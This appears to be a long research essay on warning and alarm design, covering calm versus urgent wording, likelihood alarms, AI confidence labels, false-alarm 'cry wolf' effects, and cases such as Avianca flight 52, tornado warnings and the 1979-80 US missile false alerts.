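Most of the staff (71%) preferred the new sounds, and they reported feeling more motivated to attend to the monitor. But their mistakes about medium-priority alarms doubled, from 44 to 88 out of 231, and they often mistook these alarms for low-priority ones. Hunn and colleagues point out that the monitors also show priority in colour and text, so staff who mishear an alarm can correct themselves by looking at the screen.

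Gasciauskaite and colleagues collected written comments at the same hospital over the same months, apparently from the same people, so their study isn't independent confirmation. Among comments about how staff felt about the alarms, the share expressing a positive emotion rose from 27% to 52%. The share describing poor functionality also rose, from 12% to 23%. One person wrote that the new alarms often went unnoticed in hectic situations. Among comments about what to change, the share asking for clearer differences between alarms rose from 10% to 32%.

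Neither study measured how quickly staff responded or what happened to patients. Hunn and colleagues explain that such effects are hard to detect because serious events under anaesthesia are rare and have many causes. Two of the study's authors work for Sen Sound, although a university statistician with no connection to Philips did the analysis. The ratings came from a new questionnaire, and answers to its questions about appeal were not very consistent with one another.

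Philips also kept the high-priority alarms insistent, so the redesign did not test an even tone. Staff became better at recognising the high-priority alarms, perhaps because the softer ones no longer sounded so similar. This result fits urgency mapping at least as well as the case for calm.

### Avianca flight 52

The hardest case for this view is the crash of Avianca flight 52 on 25 January 1990. The Boeing 707 from Colombia ran out of fuel while preparing for a second attempt to land at New York's Kennedy airport and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The first officer, who did all the talking on the radio, gave the warnings. The crew stayed calm, and the air traffic controllers, who were the operators here, didn't realise how serious the situation was.

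The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) that bad weather had led controllers to hold the plane in the air three times, for a total of 1 hour and 17 minutes. At 20:44, during the third hold, a controller told the crew to expect a further delay. The first officer replied, "I think we need priority." He said they could wait about five minutes, then added that they could no longer reach Boston, their alternate airport, without running out of fuel.

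A second controller, who was listening in, missed the remark about Boston. He phoned the next control centre and said only that the plane could hold for five more minutes. The controller there treated the flight as routine and had it fly a full circle to space it from other traffic. The crew seem to have believed that the controllers had understood them, as one crew member said in the cockpit, "They are giving us priority."

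At 21:23 the plane abandoned its first landing attempt. The captain told the first officer to say that they were in an emergency. The first officer confirmed the new heading and added that they were running out of fuel. The captain repeated the order and twice asked the first officer whether he had passed the message on. He said yes both times. A controller then proposed to take the plane about 15 miles northeast before turning it back, and asked whether it had enough fuel for that. The first officer replied, "I guess so thank you very much." When the engines began to fail six minutes later, he still asked for "priority" and didn't use the word "emergency".

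He didn't sound alarmed either. After federal regulators played the tapes in public, the Roanoke Times' *Pilots Faced Fatal Crash Calmly, Tapes Show* (1990) described an "eerie calm" in his conversations with the controllers.

The controllers, however, blamed the wording. Cushman (1990), in *New Disclosure in Inquiry On Avianca Plane Crash*, reports that they testified that the crew asked for priority but never said "minimum fuel" or "fuel emergency", so they didn't respond urgently. They told the NTSB that they would have responded immediately to "mayday", "pan, pan, pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" didn't require any specific response. The first two controllers thought the plane could wait five minutes and would then have to fly to Boston. When they cleared it to leave the holding pattern for Kennedy, they believed they had given the crew what it asked for.

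The NTSB found this reasonable but was concerned that controllers attached so little significance to "priority", which their own handbook defined as precedence based on urgency or importance. Saul Pertuz, an Avianca captain, accused the controllers of "demanding prescribed phrases" at the expense of common sense. He had some grounds for complaint, because Boeing's bulletins told crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling". Cushman notes that the airline and the controllers were trying to blame each other.

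The NTSB blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and failing to communicate the emergency. It listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Board member Christopher Hart dissented on that point because "mayday" and "emergency" were already standard.

An alarmed voice might have prompted the controllers to ask more questions. In *Right Word Crucial*, a press article that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) posted online in 2022, a former controller says he was trained to notice subtle tones in a pilot's voice and could sometimes sense trouble that the pilot hadn't mentioned. A calm voice therefore removes a clue that might make up for a badly worded message.

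But tone would have been an unreliable substitute for the word "emergency". The controller who ordered the full circle knew about the earlier exchange only from a colleague's phone call. Any worry in the first officer's voice could easily have been lost in that call, but the word would have been simple to pass on. Under FAA rules, it would also have required controllers to give the flight maximum assistance. The best time to say it was during the third hold, about 47 minutes before the crash. The NTSB thought the accident may have been inevitable by the time the captain asked for the word to be used.

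### A calm speaker and a mild message

People who ask for a calm warning may mean that the speaker should not sound alarmed, or that the words should not express alarm. A pilot can say "mayday" in a flat voice or ask for "priority" in a frightened one. The first officer of flight 52 sounded calm and used mild words, and the controllers' testimony suggests that the mild words were the main problem.

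The case for calm supports only an even tone of voice. Arrabito's actors said the same warning words in every style, so his experiments show that a clear warning can still work in a flat voice, but they didn't test vaguer words. Philips softened the sound of its alarms but didn't change when they went off. Startle comes mainly from how a warning sounds, so replacing "emergency" with "priority" would do little to prevent it.

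If a calm voice makes a danger seem less pressing, the words have to convey the urgency. The NTSB suggested that pilots and controllers could agree that "emergency low fuel" means the tanks will be dry in 20 minutes. A pilot could then say the phrase calmly and the controller would still know how much time was left. Operators can also ask about anything unclear. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), issued less than four weeks after the crash, urged the FAA to brief controllers on the need to do so.

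A written message has no voice, so "calm" can only describe its words and punctuation, which makes it easier to weaken the message by accident. Dana's assistant could leave out the greeting and exclamation mark and write, "Breathing alarm, bed 12. Go now." This is calm and still includes the alarm and what to do. A designer who told the model to avoid worrying nurses might instead get "Bed 12 may be worth a look when you have a moment." If the patient had stopped breathing, that wording would repeat the first officer's mistake.

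The crew of flight 52 could read their fuel gauges, so they had good reason to declare an emergency. The assistant, by contrast, has only an alarm that is probably false, and Dana would not learn that from either a calm voice or a plain statement of the danger.

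## The view that a warning should say how likely it is to be true

Some researchers would have a warning state how likely it is to be true, as in "Breathing alarm, bed 12. About 1 in 50 of these alarms is real." The idea goes back at least to *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), in which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that show how probable the danger is. They expected such alarms to help operators handling several tasks decide what to attend to.

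The argument is that Dana, the nurse, can decide well whether to respond only if she knows both how likely the alarm is to be true and what she would have to drop. The monitoring system has data on whether the alarm is true, but only Dana knows what she would have to drop.

### When a response is worth its cost

The choice between a needless trip and a neglected patient comes down to a threshold for p, the probability that the alarm is true. Responding has the same cost, C, either way. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, where L is the loss that a response would prevent. Responding is therefore the better choice when

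p × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ L

Suppose calling the rapid response team does 20 units of harm, because its doctors have to leave other patients, and leaving a deteriorating patient without the team does 100. Dana should call the team if p is above 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. The alarm for bed 12 has only a 1.9% chance of being true, so she shouldn't call because of the alarm alone.

She could also look at the patient first. Suppose looking carries a loss of 1 unit and always shows whether he is in danger. Her average loss would be 1.9 units if she ignored the alarm and about 1.4 units if she looked (1 unit plus a 1.9% chance of the 20-unit call), so she should look. With these losses, looking is the best choice for any probability of danger between 1.25% and 95%. Above 95%, she should call the team straight away.

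An alarm that only sounds or stays silent can't help Dana tell a 2% case from a 96% one. The harm from answering an alarm also changes during a shift. If she is helping another patient who is choking, leaving him might do 50 units of harm, and the 1.9% alarm would no longer justify the walk. A designer can't allow for that when choosing the alarm's threshold months earlier.

### How a likelihood alarm works

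A likelihood alarm keeps the single threshold of an ordinary two-state alarm and adds a higher one. A reading between the two produces a warning, often amber, and a reading above both produces a red alarm. Extreme readings are more likely to come from a real danger, so red alarms are true more often than amber warnings. The system gives the same number of alerts as before but sorts them by how likely they are to be true.

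These levels are easy to confuse with levels of urgency. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, contrast likelihood alarms with collision warnings that become stronger as impact gets closer. An amber light could mean a probable false alarm in one system and a serious danger with some time left to respond in another, so operators need to know which kind they are using.

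### What operators did with 100 alerts

Wiczorek and Manzey had sixty people run a simulated chemical plant. The participants did subtraction sums to order chemicals, while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. If they believed an alert, they clicked a button to repair the container.

With the two-state alarm, every alert was a red light with a message that the molecular weight was "too high". With the likelihood alarm, most of these alerts were instead an amber light with the message "possibly too high". The amber light and the hedged wording always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All participants first practised with feedback, which let them learn how often each kind of alert was right.

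The two-state alarm had a validity of 0.43. In the graded version, the validity was 0.29 for warnings and 0.88 for alarms. These figures determine how many alerts fell into each level. If a is the share of alerts that were red alarms, then

0.88a + 0.29(1 − a) = 0.43

which gives a ≈ 0.24. Out of 100 alerts, about 24 would be alarms and 76 would be warnings. The table shows how participants responded when they had no way to check an alert. The last two rows are estimates, which assume that people responded equally often to true and false alerts of the same kind.

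| | Two-state alarm | Graded: red alarms | Graded: amber warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 24 | 76 |
| Share that drew a response | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| True alerts answered | 30 of 43 | 21 of 21 | 7 of 22 |
| False alerts answered | 40 of 57 | 3 of 3 | 17 of 54 |

The likelihood alarm cut needless repairs from 40 to 20, while repairs of real faults hardly changed (30 against 28). The cry-wolf effect remained, but it now occurred with the amber warnings, which were usually right to ignore.

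Participants lost two points for a needless repair and two for a missed fault, so a repair was worth making only if the alert was more likely true than false. People with the likelihood alarm followed that rule fairly closely. People with the two-state alarm would have lost fewer points by ignoring it completely. On a ward, where missing a real event is much worse than a needless trip, it would be dangerous to ignore two-thirds of the warnings when 29% of them are true. The experiment shows that people adjust to an alert's probability, but not that they would do so correctly when one mistake is far worse than the other.

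Other participants could look at the raw data before deciding. They checked 92% of the two-state alerts and 92% of the amber warnings, but only 37% of the red alarms. Dana should act similarly in the example, checking the uncertain cases and acting at once on the nearly certain ones. These participants made equally few wrong decisions with both systems, but those with the likelihood alarm completed more sums.

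### More levels, or a stricter alarm

Later experiments in the same simulated plant tested whether adding more warning levels would help further. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared two-state, three-level and four-level alarms with 44 students. The four-level version split the warnings into yellow ones ("potentially too high"), which were true 18% of the time, and amber ones ("probably too high"), which were true half the time. On average, students responded to 1 of the 34 yellow warnings, 12 of the 18 amber ones and all 16 red alarms. They made fewer wrong decisions with each added level. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, while the number of missed faults did not fall significantly.

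Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, also found that four levels led to more correct decisions than three, this time with 48 participants. A fifth level brought no further improvement.

*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey) found no significant difference between alarms with three and four levels in an experiment with sixty students. Four levels helped students tell faulty containers from good ones better than the usual sensitive two-state alarm, but three did not. The best system was a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold, whose alerts were true 69% of the time. As configured, it gave no alert for about a quarter of the faulty containers, but its users still missed the fewest faults because they responded to nearly every alarm.

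Most people with the four-level alarm used it as if it had fewer levels. Ten of the fourteen ignored most yellow warnings, as if no alarm had sounded, and half responded to nearly all amber warnings, as if they were red. This is a problem for supporters of likelihood alarms, because if operators reduce several levels to "act" and "don't act", a designer could get the same result by making the alarm stricter and leaving the probability out.

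Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers would build an alarm that stays silent during real events, since they could be held responsible for the consequences. They suggest an alarm with four levels as a compromise. Whether a strict threshold is suitable also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It worked well in a game where either kind lost two points and nearly a third of containers were faulty, but an alarm that missed a quarter of the patients who stopped breathing would be unacceptable on most wards.

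Some studies found little or no benefit from graded alarms. Sorkin and the Kantowitzes tested only four people, and the graded alarm helped them judge the alerts better only when their other task was hard. Wickens and Colcombe gave 24 student pilots both two-level and three-level alerts for nearby aircraft. The third level did not generally improve the pilots' detection of conflicts. In the first of two experiments, their errors on a simulated flying task were about 7% larger with three levels than with two.

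Wiczorek and Manzey object that this wasn't really a likelihood alarm, because the middle level marked aircraft that would pass three or four miles away and so showed distance rather than probability. Their objection is only partly convincing. In the first experiment, the middle alert was right 10 times out of 21 and the top one 30 times out of 37, so the pilots could have used the levels to judge how likely a conflict was.

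*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reports four experiments with this kind of display, some with an added memory task. Graded alerts did not make up for the disruption that a lower threshold caused. The pilots were busy flying, and a third kind of alert may have given them more to interpret.

### Confidence shown beside AI advice

An AI adviser can attach a level of confidence to each answer, much as a likelihood alarm does to each alert. Researchers have mostly tested this with puzzles and pictures rather than alarms. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a simulated AI and could then change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles.

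The study's "confidence scores" were words meaning that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. Fregosi and colleagues avoided percentages because people interpret the same percentage differently. Earlier researchers had treated 75% as high confidence in one study and as medium in another.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with confidence labels that were high for right answers and low for wrong ones. It rose by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. A real system probably couldn't achieve the 20-point gain, because even a well-calibrated adviser is wrong one time in ten when it gives 90% confidence, whereas the labels that produced this gain were never misleading.

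Fregosi and colleagues also measured two kinds of mistake: giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and rejecting correct advice after starting with a wrong answer. The table gives odds ratios that compare each mistake with the better choice, so a figure above 1 means the mistake was more common.

| AI's stated confidence | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
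| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence made people more likely to accept wrong advice, but people who started with the right answer still usually kept it. The low label had a larger effect on correct advice, and most people who needed that advice rejected it. But everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of these differences may come from the puzzles rather than the labels. That might explain why a medium label led to fewer harmful switches than a low one.

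Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, did express the AI's confidence as a percentage. They asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photo showed, before and after seeing the AI's answer and stated confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

Inflated percentages led people to accept wrong advice 41% of the time, up from 28%. Deflated ones led them to reject correct advice 83% of the time, up from 73%. The advice improved people's accuracy by 12 points when the percentages were accurate on average, and by about 7 points when they were too high or too low.

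### Low probabilities and rare true warnings

Operators who read "1 in 50" on every breathing alarm may stop going to the bedside and eventually miss a patient who has stopped breathing. The plant experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Of the 43 real faults behind the alerts, 22 came with an amber warning, and participants ignored roughly two-thirds of those warnings. In the puzzle study, low confidence also led people to reject correct advice.

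Defenders can reply that people also ignore alarms that leave out the probability. Participants ignored about 30% of the two-state alerts and, by the estimates above, missed 13 real faults, nearly as many as the 15 missed with the likelihood alarm. The likelihood alarm saved needless work but didn't reduce the number of misses.

Operators can also respond to a doubtful alert by checking it instead of ignoring it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians using AI information about simulated patients, moderate risk scores helped clinicians prioritize gathering more information. One clinician agreed with a statement that a patient was "as likely as not" to need drugs that raise blood pressure.

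Nobody in these experiments faced a 2% chance of something catastrophic, though, which is very different from a moderate risk. The least likely warnings in the plant experiments were true 18% of the time, and students ignored nearly all of them, which was sensible when both mistakes were equally bad. Checking was also easy in the plant, where one click showed whether a warning was true, while a nurse may have to walk the length of a ward and still be unsure.

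The cost rule suggests that a warning could state the severity of the possible loss alongside its probability. A probability of 1 in 50 sounds like a reason not to act only if the operator forgets how large the loss might be. These studies don't show whether adding the severity would keep nurses checking after their fortieth false alarm of the night.

### Misleading numbers

A percentage can also make a poor estimate look well founded. In the city-photo experiment, only 26% of the people who saw inflated percentages realised that the AI was overconfident. Most thought its confidence was about right. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the mismatch and gave them feedback on their answers. 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants accepted wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its correct advice, so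 their results were no better overall.

Experience may teach people to allow for an AI's overconfidence better than a disclaimer does. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answers were right. Those who saw an overconfident AI learned to discount its percentages, and their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.

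They learned this in fifty trials with feedback after each one, and the AI was right in half of them. If 1 alarm in 50 is true, a nurse who sees fifty alarms will see about one real event, which is too few to show whether "2%" should have been "4%". She may also never find out what happened after she handed over the patient. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI advisers, people adjusted to an adviser's record only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

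Replacing "80%" with "probably" might not protect operators from an inflated estimate. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, gave people an aid for judging whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. The aid was right 93% of the time and expressed its certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or words. People performed about equally well with each format and underused the aid with all of them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and its effect depended on the quality of the explanation.

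The source of the number matters more than how precise it looks. A hospital could count how many of its last 1,000 breathing alarms were true and put that figure in the message, so a language model wouldn't have to judge its own accuracy. But someone would have to record whether each alarm was true, and the figure would be an average for the ward, which could be much too low for a particular patient.

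## The view that the record of false alarms matters more than delivery

Dana, the nurse, has answered the breathing alarm dozens of times and usually found the patient asleep with a loose sensor, so she may not need the hospital to print the share of true alarms in every message. On this view, she will treat the next alarm as probably false whether the message sounds urgent, calm or carefully qualified.

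On this view, an operator hears the same alarm hundreds of times and often finds out afterwards whether it was true. More forceful wording might get some extra responses in its first week, but she learns from each false alarm after that to discount the new wording too. The only lasting way to get operators to keep responding is therefore to make the alarms right more often, through better sensors, stricter thresholds or finger sensors that stay clipped on.

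If this is correct, people's responses should follow alarm validity even when the sound and wording of the alarm never change.

### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

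Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share p of alarms is true and she answers that same share at random, she is right when she answers a true alarm or ignores a false one:

share of correct decisions = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose 25% of alarms are true and an operator who can't tell which ones matches that rate by responding to 25% of them. She would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if she ignored them all. On a ward, where a miss could be fatal, matching would leave three out of four real events unanswered.

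People seem to match probabilities by intuition more than by calculation. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people did it with money at stake, even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Many of them rated always picking the likelier option as the better strategy once it was described to them. A short explanation may therefore change a habit formed by experience, which would count against the idea that only the record matters.

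### The same voice with a different record

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) varied an alarm's mistakes while keeping its delivery the same. Thirty-two students used a joystick to stop a ball drifting out of a box while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and students had to press a key when it did. Three of the four groups had an automated aid whose synthesised voice said "one" when it detected a failure.

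| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Correct silences | Seconds to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 |

Every student with an aid heard the same voice say the same word, but frequent false alarms made students about four times slower to respond to a true one. These students were also slower than those with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. Of their 72 alarms, 40 were true, a very high proportion by the standards of many hospital wards. They still responded to 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably slower because they checked the gauge first.

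False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, the willingness to take no precautions while an alarm is silent. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But before any alarm, they controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses reduced reliance without affecting compliance. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage overall than misses, perhaps because people notice them at once and lose trust in the whole system.

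The voice spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, so a less troubling explanation is that the students read the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubted this because the students took longer to decide once the alarm came. That doesn't settle the matter, since somebody can look early and still hesitate.

### When operators can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and sounded for 40% of good ones. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. The experimenters varied this share only by changing how many containers were faulty, from about 5% in the 10% group to about 82% in the 90% group.

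| Experiment | Students | Checking an alarm | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Impossible | Answered about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | Took about 8 seconds | Checked almost all alarms |
| 3 | 60 | Took about 14 seconds | Checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with an extra task | Ignored most alarms |

In the first experiment, average response rates rose with validity, much as Bliss and colleagues had found. But individual students used different strategies. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all. Those who answered some usually answered more than matching would predict. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm sounded.

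The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared in the second experiment, when students could check the raw data. Even when 90% of alarms were false, no student ignored nearly all of them. Students with less reliable alarms also made better decisions. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, while students whose alarms were true 70% of the time responded correctly to 82%, because they more often obeyed the alarm without checking the data.

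Checking alarms reduced the students' other work. In the three groups with the least valid alarms, students completed about 61 orders in their other task, compared with about 75 when checking was impossible. Nearly doubling the time each check took had little effect on checking, but adding a third task reduced it. A quarter of the students with the least valid alarm then ignored more than 90% of its alerts, although most students whose alarms were true 30% of the time kept checking.

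Operators can therefore keep paying attention to an alarm even if it has often been false, as long as they can check it easily and have time to do so. On a busy night, Dana may not have an easy way to check or the time to do it.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they had not designed their experiments specifically to detect this effect. Their result conflicts with Dixon and colleagues' result and with the earlier digit-search study. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that whether false alarms reduce reliance may depend on what people think is at stake.

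Their 72 students did a similar digit search and could look again for a small penalty. Half believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which gave red "target" and green "no target" cues. The rest believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, whose cues were two shades of blue. With a system prone to false alarms, the cancer-screening group looked again more often than any other group, after both kinds of cue. Those using the same system to sort tissue looked again least often. With the other systems, the framing made no clear difference.

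Wiczorek and Meyer changed the story, the colours and the labels together, so the wording alone may not have caused the difference. But two groups whose alarms had identical records behaved very differently, and the presentation mattered most when the record was poor. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that delivery matters little.

### Getting more responses from the same alarm

Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) tried to reverse the cry-wolf effect without making the alarm more accurate. They raised response rates both by making alarms more urgent and by telling people that the alarms were more reliable than they really were. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, had found that an alarm's criticality modestly changed how often, how quickly and how accurately students responded. Delivery evidently has some effect even when people are learning from false alarms.

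An experimenter's description of an alarm can also form part of its record. Dixon and colleagues told their students in advance which kind of mistake the aid would make. Manzey and colleagues gave theirs a practice run with feedback and then a table of the alarm's hits and errors. Neither experiment shows what people would have learned from experience alone.

Operators who find out which alarms were true should quickly notice if the alarms' reliability has been greatly exaggerated. Suppose a hospital tells Dana that half of its breathing alarms are real, when the figure is 2%. If half were real, ten alarms in a row would all be false only about once in a thousand times, but Dana might see this on her first night. A small exaggeration could go unnoticed for months because real events are so rare.

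After 100 practice trials with feedback, most of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study could estimate the alarm's errors quite closely, and their responses became more extreme in the second half of the first experiment. Operators would therefore believe a false claim longest where they get the least feedback.

Dana can't disprove extra urgency as she could a numerical claim, but she may learn to discount it too if the hospital uses it for every alarm.

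Telling operators that an alarm is more reliable than it is would be dishonest, even if it saved lives. A false figure could lead Dana to leave a patient who needed her more. Once she found out, she would have reason to doubt the hospital's honest figures too.

Clear, binding orders can get the same response honestly, and Manzey and colleagues recommend them when operators can't check an alarm and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Pilots already have such a rule for their collision-avoidance system. A hospital could tell nurses to answer every breathing alarm while admitting that most will be false. The urgency of an alarm should be honest too. A hospital can fairly raise it because a stopped breath is dangerous, but doing so because nurses have stopped listening conceals the problem.

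### Air traffic control

Working operators have years of experience with their alarms, so the cry-wolf effect should be easy to find among them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for it at five American facilities. Controllers there receive an alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. The researchers used radar tracks around 497 alerts to determine whether each was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long that took.

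Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there were no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

This result fits the experiments in which students could check the alarms. A controller is already watching the aircraft on radar, so most alerts concern something she has seen or can see at a glance. The result applies less to an operator like Dana, who is in another room when the alarm goes off. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a small effect.

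False alerts are much more common in some places. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route flights were nuisances, based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. A nuisance alert may be correct but unnecessary, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. Controllers who cope well when half their alerts are false might not cope well when nearly all of them are.

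### Tornado warnings

Most people who receive a tornado warning can't check it against a radar screen, and about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. If a warning system's record matters most, we would expect people in places with more false alarms to take fewer precautions and suffer more casualties.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found the second of these effects in American records up to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, with other factors held constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The pattern held when the researchers measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

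The study also bears on where to set an alarm's threshold, because false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size on casualties. Forecasters who issued warnings more readily might therefore lose as many lives through disbelief as they saved by catching more tornadoes.

Some forecasters think people died in 2011 because false alarms had led them to ignore tornado warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes James Spann, a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false. He has "no doubt" that the high rate killed people that year. According to the article, the National Weather Service came to a similar conclusion about the tornado in Joplin, Missouri. These judgements were made after the disasters and can't show how many of the dead had heard the warning and dismissed it.

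Surveys of the public have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms affect how people respond to warnings. In one, a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted how residents responded, but it didn't predict what they thought the rate was. People also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. A family that hears a siren and later learns that a tornado hit the next town may think the warning was right. Four other surveys, with 4,162 people in the southeastern states, found little evidence that false alarms make the public complacent.

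The casualty study measured the outcome forecasters care about most, but not whether anyone had ignored a warning. The surveys asked about behaviour but relied on self-reports. If residents don't know their county's false-alarm rate, it is hard to see how they could adjust their responses to it, unless they have picked up a general sense of whether warnings are worth heeding. Counties with many false alarms might also differ from others in unmeasured ways. The tornado evidence makes a cry-wolf effect plausible, but it is too mixed to show that the record of false alarms outweighs everything else.

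### American missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

Missile warnings are an unusually hard case for this view, because almost all of them have been false and the consequences of missing a real attack are so severe. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports on an investigation for the U.S. Senate. When a satellite or radar picked up something that might be a launch, officers at four command posts held a conference call. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine calls and 147 to assess possible threats to North America. None of the calls turned out to concern an attack.

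Four of these incidents led to a call with more senior officers. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile launched from a submarine. A long run of false alarms had not made William Odom, a White House military aide, indifferent. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how he was left wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

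The next alarm came on 9 November. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, relayed defense secretary Harold Brown's account that a simulated attack meant for testing had got into the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assesses missile warnings. The display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines and apparently did not indicate that they were part of a test. NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false.

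Within a minute, officers elsewhere noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that they conclusively dismissed the threat in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane had taken off by then. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that low tension with the Soviet Union had made people sceptical from the start.

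On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon afterward 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to President Carter, says that in less than two minutes the command sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Four minutes later the screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed.

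These screens showed exact numbers with no indication of how certain they were. Officers concluded within minutes that the numbers were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the counts didn't follow the course of any plausible attack, and the command posts were seeing different data. A faulty chip had caused the error. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

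Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again, although the same system had just given a major false alarm. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of a missile attack. The system's record made no difference because he wasn't supposed to weigh it. The rule was defensible, since starting an engine does little harm and bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape.

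Brown still worried about the cry-wolf effect, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who were good at spotting bad data would have recognised a real attack that began with bad data.

NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its own staff a display of what it was sending to other command posts. The military did not make the displays more forceful. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper, Strategic Air Command would in future wait until either NORAD reported enough confidence in the system or the sensors themselves showed missiles.

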